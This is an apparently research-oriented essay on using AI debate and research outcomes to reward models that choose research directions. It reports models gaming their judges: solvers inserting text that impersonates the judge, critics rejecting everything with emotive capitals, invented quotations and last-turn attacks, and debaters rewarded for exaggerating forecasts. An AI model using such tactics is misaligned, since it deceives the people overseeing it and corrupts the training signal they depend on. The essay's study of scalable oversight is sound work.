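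In the laboratory's debate each side has a fixed direction to defend. Training can then change how well the debaters argue, but not which direction they recommend. Most of the recent experiments instead let one model, the proposer, choose its own answer. A critic attacks the answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In the laboratory's case, the proposer would learn to recommend whichever direction the judge accepts more often. Suppose again that A is worth 10 on average and B is worth 6:

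| Judge | Accepts A | Accepts B | Proposer learns to recommend | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 70% | A | 10 |
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | A | 10 |
| Prefers plans that sound safe | 50% | 60% | B | 6 |

The harsh judge rejects most proposals for A, the better direction, but still teaches the proposer to choose A because it accepts A more often than B. The judge that prefers safe-sounding plans teaches the proposer to choose B, and longer training only makes that choice more consistent. The acceptance rates can also change during training. If the proposer finds a misleading argument that raises the harsh judge's acceptance of B from 10% to 40%, the proposer will switch to B.

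Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a way to measure how much a judge rewards honesty. Their "agent score difference" is

log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is how strongly the judge believes a model that argues for the true answer, and p(false) is how strongly it believes a model that argues for the false one. If these are 80% and 60%, the difference is 0.29, so honesty pays. In a small test on school mathematics questions, debate produced a larger difference than the alternatives. But nobody can calculate the difference without knowing which answer is true.

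### Training on mathematics problems

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate, using reading questions with known answers. The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a better test of what happens over a long training run. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it.

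| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict on the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on an unaided judge's verdicts and training on the truth:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The two-point gain is small. The statistical analysis gives a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

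The difference after the peak is more important. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions included such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver stayed close to its peak accuracy, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the correct answers for much longer. This is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop training.

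The critic's behaviour is less encouraging. It was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques full of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.

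In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Fifty words are enough to point out a wrong line of algebra, but the limit would be a bigger problem in a debate about research strategy, where a critic would struggle to explain in 150 words why a ten-year plan rests on a bad assumption.

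Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer when they use the trained model, so they don't mind if the critic lies during training, as long as the solver improves. A laboratory could likewise train a model to propose research directions and use only its first proposal. But if the laboratory wanted to read both sides before choosing between A and B, it would have to rely on a critic that had learned to object to almost everything.

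In one of the smaller experiments, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, with no critic. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The test was preliminary, but it is a bad sign for the laboratory, which also poses a comparison between two options. In another small experiment, the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whatever that was. It improved only slowly. The same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the team trained it to do that directly, so knowing the correct verdict was evidently not enough to persuade this judge.

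### Critics that object to everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with smaller, openly available models. Their proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. With the weaker of their two judges, its final accuracy was between the results from one-sided persuasion and from training on correct answers. But after about 50 training steps, this judge began rejecting many more correct solutions.

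The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotive language. In the longer version of the game, it would first agree that the solution was correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word.

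The proposer could keep improving while the judge got worse because the update rule compares each reward with the average. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more than average and become more common, as with the harsh judge in the earlier table. The improvement would stop if the critic became equally persuasive against correct and wrong solutions. The published results come from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the one-sided baseline, so the advantage of debate is less certain than the critic's bad habits.

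Kenton and colleagues also found that weakening the judge made the critic's tactics worse. When they stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic routinely invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored much of the lost accuracy, but the solver also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

### What the judge does with a critique

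A critique can help only if the judge uses it well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without training any models. They used five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. For three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further replies added no detectable improvement.

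For the other two pairs, debate didn't help. Their critics were no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and their judges checked the work less once they had a critique to read. One of these judges did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same team, added mathematics problems and again found that debate helps only if the judge is capable enough.

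Elasky and colleagues hope eventually to reward models for research ideas and experimental designs, but they say they haven't shown that debate works for these. While a judge can run a critic's counterexample against a program, it can't test a critic's claim about what a field will look like in five years, so it mostly has to rely on the critic's opinion.

It isn't clear that the critic needs training either. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge rates highest. On programming problems, this selection raised the judge's ratings but made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting the most effective critiques gave no clear further benefit. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast,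 found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

A more elaborate protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to handle obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it judges most wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough to check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play this game on reading questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one.

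Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. The claim about scale is hard to establish with models of one to eight billion parameters. The prover barely changed during the main run, which looks more like learning nothing than learning the wrong thing. Still, a proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that models will learn it in training.

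### Would people be harder to fool?

People are vulnerable to persuasive tricks too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tactic moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The team kept only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure may be too high for ordinary debates. But reinforcement learning selects in a similar way, keeping whatever sways the judge over thousands of debates.

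People can still learn from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, non-experts chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Guessing would score 50%, so they remained quite unreliable. AI judges started out more accurate but benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

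Human judges would also be far too slow for most of the judging. One of Wells and colleagues' training runs used about 51,000 debates. At 15 minutes per debate, the time Liu and colleagues allowed for their whole task, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to judge them all.

### Training without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that the judge was rejecting correct solutions or that accuracy had peaked. Without known answers, researchers can measure how persuasive an argument is but not whether it should have persuaded anyone. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how arguments changed AI judges' answers to hard legal questions, but did not try to evaluate the quality of their decisions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions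 and acknowledges that its design could not measure the judge's accuracy.

If the laboratory trains a proposer on research-strategy debates, a rising reward won't by itself show whether the proposals are improving. Kenton and colleagues saw reward rise without a critic while the solver was getting worse. A stable win rate wouldn't show whether the proposals are improving either, because the proposer and critic could both be getting better at misleading the judge.

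The laboratory would have some ways to check. Anyone reading the debates would notice a proposer that impersonates the judge or a critic that writes in capitals. A well-written but overconfident forecast would be much harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. Such a judge could reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but not mistakes that both judges make. If both wrongly assume that future AI systems will resemble today's, they will approve the same bad proposals.

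Wells and colleagues also mention the option of occasionally testing the judge on questions with known answers. This is fairly promising because many tricks work on any subject. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A critic that learned to bluster about research strategy would therefore probably bluster about algebra too, where the laboratory could catch it. But a mathematics test would miss tricks that depend on the subject, such as choosing a flattering historical precedent.

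### Down to the smallest claims

Debate is supposed to reduce a hard question to one that the judge can answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can look up how long a passport takes without knowing much about either place.

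From their earlier argument over whether A's pilot study used a toy problem, the laboratory's debaters could reach claims like these:

| Claim | Debater | What the judge can do before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Another group repeated the pilot on a realistic problem | A | Read the paper |
| The effect disappeared in that group's largest test | B | Read the paper and check the data |
| The method will work on the systems people use in two years | A | Decide whether this sounds plausible |
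| Two other groups will solve the problem anyway | B | Count the groups, then guess what they will achieve |
| Without this team, nobody will work on B for a decade | B | Decide whether this sounds plausible |

The judge can check the claims about the paper. The other claims are forecasts or counterfactuals, and splitting them into smaller claims mostly produces more forecasts. For example, whether the method will work in two years might depend on how large future systems are and how they are trained, and nobody can look those up either.

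These are often the claims that decide the matter. Earlier, A had a one-in-five chance of a result worth 50. Suppose this comes from an 80% chance that the pilot's result is sound and, if it is, a 25% chance that the method will work on future systems:

0.80 × 0.25 × 50 = 10

If the debate proves that the pilot is sound, A's value rises to 12.5, above B's 6. But if the debater for B then persuades the judge that the 25% probability should be 10%, A's value falls to 5, and the judge picks B. The choice depends on whether the probability is above 12%, which nobody can establish before the verdict.

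Training would probably make debaters more careful about claims that the judge can check. A debater that misreports a paper will usually lose once its opponent quotes the relevant passage, so misreporting should become less common. Exaggerating a forecast is safer, because the opponent can respond only with a different forecast. Debaters would therefore have a reason to argue less about the paper and more about forecasts, where the more persuasive debater can win without being right.

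But some forecasts are easier to assess than others. The debater for A could show that eight of 40 similar methods later worked on larger systems, and the judge could check those cases. The debaters might still disagree about which methods count as similar, and the failures may not have been published. But the judge doesn't need an exact probability. If the evidence shows that it is between 15% and 30%, A is better throughout that range. If the evidence shows only that it is between 8% and 20%, the debate hasn't settled the choice, and a good judge would give a score close to 50%.

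### The case for immediate verdicts

Verdicts are quick and cheap. Wells and colleagues estimate that a run of 100 training steps costs $250, or about half a cent per debate. The laboratory makes one large decision every two years, but its debaters could argue about thousands of past, proposed or invented decisions in a day. Kenton and colleagues think a judge's verdict is the only practical source of reward for tasks such as open-ended research. They think people should write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong.

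Collecting more verdicts reduces random error but not a consistent bias, a distinction that *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also makes. Suppose each vote by an AI judge has a 60% chance of wrongly favouring B, independently of the others. A majority of 101 votes will then be wrong 98% of the time, so the laboratory would get a very stable training signal that almost always favours the worse direction.

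A verdict also covers both options, since the judge can consider the case for B even if nobody ever works on it. This requires the debaters to present evidence about B, though it doesn't reveal Y(B). The judge can also judge decisions that will never have a clear result.

The best argument for immediate verdicts is that they can reward debaters for sound reasoning rather than lucky outcomes. A judge that reads the debate before the work begins can reward the debater arguing for A for citing the pilot accurately, giving a realistic chance of success and explaining why a result worth 50 justifies the risk. It can also mark down a debater that recommends A for a bad reason, such as a misread paper, even in the one case in five where A would have succeeded. To do this, the judge has to recognise whether a stated chance of success is realistic, and nobody has yet tested whether AI judges can do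 that for research strategy.

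## Could eventual research outcomes be used to train debaters?

The outcomes of real research decisions could in principle be used to train debaters, but no published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments train models to predict research results or news events, without debate. Outcomes are attractive for training because a debater can't change them with a persuasive argument.

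### How many outcomes does it take to beat a biased judge?

If an AI judge consistently undervalues ambitious research, collecting more of its verdicts won't correct that bias. Research outcomes are much noisier than verdicts because they depend so much on chance, but the noise averages out over many cases.

In the running example, A has a one-in-five chance of a result worth 50 and B reliably yields 6, so ambitious directions like A are better by 4 on average. Suppose the judge undervalues ambitious directions by 5 and so puts the difference at −1. The outcome of one ambitious direction, minus the 6 that a safe one would have produced, is an unbiased estimate of the difference, but its standard deviation is 20. Averaging over n independent outcomes reduces the typical error to 20/√n.

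| Independent outcomes | Typical error from outcomes | Error from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |

The outcomes overtake the judge after 16 cases, which would take the laboratory 32 years. In general they need

n > σ² / β²

where σ is the standard deviation of an outcome and β is the judge's bias. Halving the judge's bias raises the number from 16 to 64, so outcomes are most useful when the judge is bad.

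Outcomes are also biased, because money and attention make chosen directions look better than they were. If that bias is γ, the condition becomes n > σ² / (β² − γ²). With a γ of 3, the laboratory needs more than 25 outcomes, and with a γ of 5 or more, no number is enough. Shared causes also raise the number needed, because they make outcomes correlated. With γ at zero, a correlation of 0.05 raises the threshold from 16 to 76, and at 0.0625 or above no number is enough.

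Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the laboratory knows what B would have yielded. They also cover only one lesson, that ambitious directions are worth more than the judge thinks, and a debater would have to learn many such lessons.

### Learning when results arrive late

Learning theorists measure the cost of delay by its effect on regret, which is the total reward a learner loses compared with always making the best single choice. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect depends on whether the world holds still. If each option's results keep coming from the same distribution, independently of one another, delay only adds to the regret. With two options,

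regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Δ × G

where Δ is the average loss from choosing the worse option and G is the largest number of results the learner is waiting for at once.

A funder that makes five decisions a year and waits 15 years for each result has about 75 decisions awaiting results. If each wrong choice loses 4 units of value, the delay adds a loss of at most 300 units, which is what the funder would lose by choosing wrongly every time until the first result came in. Averaged over thousands of decisions, this loss is small.

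If the results can change arbitrarily over time, delay multiplies the bound on regret. Joulani and colleagues analyse a method that runs a separate copy of the learner for each outstanding result, and each copy is not used again until its result arrives. The funder would need 76 copies, each learning from one decision in 76. Regret without delay typically grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the bound rises by a factor of √76, or nearly nine.

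Both guarantees assume that the options stay the same, and both compare the learner with the best fixed strategy. Neither the assumption nor the comparison suits research. By the time the result of a 2026 decision arrives in 2041, somebody may have finished A or made it obsolete, and the laboratory will be choosing between directions that nobody had thought of in 2026. If the right strategy changes every few years, a learner can do as well as the best fixed strategy and still choose badly.

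The model that argued for A will also be long out of service. Developers could train its successor on the old record, but the update rule changes the probability of speeches the model itself produces. A 2041 model would probably never give the 2026 speech, so making that speech a little more or less likely would teach it almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues mention a milder version of this problem with human labels, which developers usually collect in advance.

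### Sharing out one result

When a result arrives, it applies to the whole debate. If the debater for A made 20 claims and A succeeded, the update rule rewards a false claim about the pilot study as much as a sound one. Forecasting systems have the same problem. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) rewards or penalizes every word of a model's reasoning according to whether its final forecast was accurate. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that bad reasoning about a yes-or-no question still has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer, and training reinforces it when it does.

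Good arguments should still do better on average, but only over many debates. If research directions supported by a certain kind of argument succeed 25% of the time and others 15%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 500 resolved debates. Some of those debates would also contribute nothing, because the judge would have made the same choice without the debate.

It is even less clear how to reward the debater whose direction nobody tried. Suppose the laboratory picks A and, as in any zero-sum game, rewards the debater for B if A fails. The debater for B would then win four times out of five even though A was the better choice. Rewarding the debater for A with Y(A) − Y(B) would fix this, since that reward would average 4, but the laboratory never observes Y(B).

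### Occasional random choices

The laboratory could estimate Y(B) by sometimes choosing B at random and dividing the result by the probability of that choice, as decision markets do with their payments. Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting:

estimate of Y(B) = Y(B) / P(B) if the laboratory chooses B, and 0 if it doesn't

where P(B) is the probability of choosing B. If P(B) is 5%, B's result of 6 counts as 120 whenever the laboratory chooses B. With the same calculation for A, the estimated difference is right on average, although each decision reveals only one side of it.

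The estimate from a single decision has a standard deviation of 35. Reducing the standard error to 2, half the true difference, would take the laboratory about 308 decisions, or more than 600 years. There is also a 36% chance that the laboratory wouldn't choose B at all in its first 20 decisions. Choosing by a fair coin toss barely helps, because much of the noise comes from A's rare successes, and it raises the average loss from 0.2 to 2 per decision.

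A better method starts from a forecast for each direction and applies the weighting only to the forecast's error. If the forecasts are 10 for A and 6 for B, the standard deviation falls to about 21, and 105 decisions are enough. Bad forecasts make the estimate noisier but leave its average correct. The judge could supply these forecasts, and outcomes would slowly correct them. This could work for month-long pilots, where choosing at random risks little, but 105 two-year commitments would still be impractical.

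### Training the judge on outcomes

Another option is to train the judge on research outcomes and keep rewarding the debaters based on its verdicts. The judge could then use what it learned from the same outcomes in any number of debates, and the debaters wouldn't have to wait to see how each research direction turned out.

Judges can learn from outcomes when research is quick to test. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for AI benchmarks. A small model trained on most of these pairs picked the higher-scoring idea in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) had reported 63.6% accuracy on a similar task and suggested using such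 a predictor as a reward model.

These pairs avoid the missing counterfactual because researchers had the resources to try both ideas on the same benchmark. They wouldn't have the resources to try two directions that each need 20 researcher-years. Leaderboards also leave out ideas that failed before publication.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system closer to what the laboratory would need. The system trains a model to propose experiments, and a second, frozen model supplies the reward by predicting how much each experiment would improve a language model. The frozen model is given records of real experiments, but nobody has to run the proposed ones. Debaters could be rewarded in the same way.

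The approach depends on past records being a guide to new situations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,653 experiments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. When a model saw records only from other training set-ups, the correlation between its predicted ranking and the true one rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Precedents also misled a simpler method, which averaged the results of similar experiments. It predicted that a change of optimiser would help a system called Nanochat, but the change made Nanochat worse because it already used an optimiser of that kind. All these experiments were small, averaging about 65 hours on a single chip, whereas most of a debate about A and B would concern much longer-range questions.

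Training would also teach the debaters to exploit the new judge's mistakes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. Another copy of Haiku graded the plans, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert. Opus's scores for the plans rose at first, then fell as the planner learned to exploit the grader's errors. Regularly retraining the grader on new feedback from Opus solved this, and needed a tenth as many grades from Opus as using Opus as the grader throughout. But an expert can grade a new plan the same day. If debaters learned to exploit a judge trained on research outcomes, the laboratory might have to wait 15 years for the outcomes needed to correct the judge.

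A judge that learns from the outcomes of easy cases may also be overconfident about hard ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) adjusted a judge's probabilities using 1,024 graded mathematics answers. On ordinary problems, training with this judge worked as well as training with the answer key. On problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. A judge of research could easily make the same mistake if it learned from decisions whose outcomes were known quickly.

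### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The laboratory could also reward debaters for giving accurate probabilities on claims that resolve soon, such as whether a pilot will replicate. This shortens the wait for feedback, and credit is easier to divide because each claim gets its own result.

Forecasting research shows that training on eventual outcomes works. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small model on questions from the betting site Polymarket and automatically generated ones. The model's average squared error on later questions was 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market. *Future-as-Label* trained another model on 5,120 questions that resolved within days or weeks, which cut its error on a separate set of questions from 0.247 to 0.179. But at five research decisions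 a year, collecting that many outcomes would take about a thousand years.

The laboratory couldn't make up for a shortage of outcomes by reusing the ones it has. In the Polymarket experiment, the model saw each question only once, because repeating questions led it to memorise the answers. Chandak and colleagues consider waiting for events too slow even for news, so they generated about 52,000 questions from old articles. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live alternative that rewards models as real events resolve.

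For debaters, the accuracy reward has to compete with the reward for winning. Suppose the reward is

share of the judge's votes − λ (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how much accuracy matters. A debater who believes a pilot has a 60% chance of replicating expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying so and 0.33 from saying 90%. With a λ of 1, exaggerating therefore costs 0.09. If it raises the debater's expected share of the votes from 50% to 65%, it is still worth doing, and λ would have to be above 1.67 to prevent it.

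Debaters could still exaggerate claims that resolve too late to be scored. Claims about what B would achieve resolve only if somebody else works on B. This method would probably make debaters more honest about the next six months, which is useful, but the choice between A and B may depend on what happens after that.

### Replaying old decisions

Training on historical decisions avoids the wait because their outcomes are already known. The laboratory could give the debaters the evidence available in 1970, have them argue about whether to keep funding neural networks, and reward them according to what happened. However, the models' training data already includes the outcome.

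Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the effect with a simple model:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

where w is how far the leaked knowledge pulls the forecast towards the truth. Suppose an honest forecaster in 1970 would have given neural networks a 10% chance of success. The squared error is 0.81. If w is 0.5, the forecast becomes 55% and the error falls to 0.20, so half of the leak produces three-quarters of the benefit. If the honest forecast had been 90%, there would have been almost nothing to gain. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising outcomes that many people wrote about.

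A debater trained this way would be rewarded for remembering outcomes, which doesn't help it judge a decision whose outcome is still unknown. Such training may even do harm. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions that contained hints about the answers, it became worse at forecasting.

Leakage is also hard to detect. Developers usually check for it by testing whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied this kind of check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorised the answers. The check still flagged four of them for leakage, because their training data was more informative about the period just after it ended than about later months.

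*TEMPO* (2026) proposes training models to use only evidence dated before a cutoff and penalising them for using anything later. This should stop a debater from citing a 2012 paper in a debate set in 1970, but it is less likely to stop a debater that remembers how the research turned out from selecting facts known in 1970 that point towards that outcome.

The surest remedy is to use a model trained only on text written before the decision. This is easy for news, where an event can resolve a few weeks after the training data ends. But for a research result that took 15 years and arrived in 2026, the training data would have to end in 2011, and the model would be a poor substitute for a current debater. Replaying past decisions also doesn't provide the counterfactual outcome, Y(B), which is missing from the historical record just as it is from the laboratory's own.

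### Simulating the outcome

If the real outcome is too far away, the judge could look at a simulated one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this method for shopping assistants in *RLHS*. Normally a user rates the assistant right after the conversation, which rewards the assistant for saying that a television has features it lacks. In their version, the rating comes after a language model has simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the user's needs.

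In a test with 200 people, the assistant trained the usual way and the one trained with simulated hindsight received similar ratings immediately after the conversation, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But people later regretted 64% of the decisions they made with the first assistant, compared with 23% for the second.

The laboratory could simulate several years of work on A and on B, then ask the judge to score the debate after reading both accounts. This avoids the delay and provides a simulated outcome for the rejected direction, which has no real one. Liang and colleagues also keep the simulator from seeing the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing from trying to influence it. The same rule would reduce a debater's incentive to exaggerate.

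However, the shopping simulator worked from a list of each product's real features. Nobody has such a list for a research direction, so the simulator would have to generate the results from its existing estimates. If those estimates rate ambitious research too low by 5, the simulator will have the same bias as the laboratory's original judge. Liang and colleagues accept that complex processes with many stages will need a more sophisticated version.

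### Practising on problems with answers

The last approach is to train debaters in fields where answers exist, such as mathematics and programming, and hope that the skills carry over to research strategy. This avoids the delay, most of the noise and the problem of the missing counterfactual during training, but it only works if the skills do carry over.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how well training on one kind of task carries over to another. They trained copies of a small model either on mathematics problems with an answer key or on everyday requests scored by a reward model. Both reached about 79% on a mathematics test. On a test of open-ended conversation, the untrained model scored 4%, the model trained on mathematics scored 30%, and the model trained on everyday requests scored 61%. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with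 answers, also scored 30%, so more training of that kind doesn't seem to improve open-ended conversation.

The training clearly transferred to conversation to some extent, though it helped less than direct training did. The true gap could be smaller, because an AI judge scored the conversation test and may have favoured the model that had learned to score well with a reward model. Conversation is also very different from debating research directions.

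For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate training carry over to problems without checkable answers. The leaderboard pairs would allow a cheap first test. Developers could train debaters on mathematics, have them argue about which of two ideas scored higher on a benchmark, and see whether a judge who read the debates picked the right one more often than a judge who didn't.
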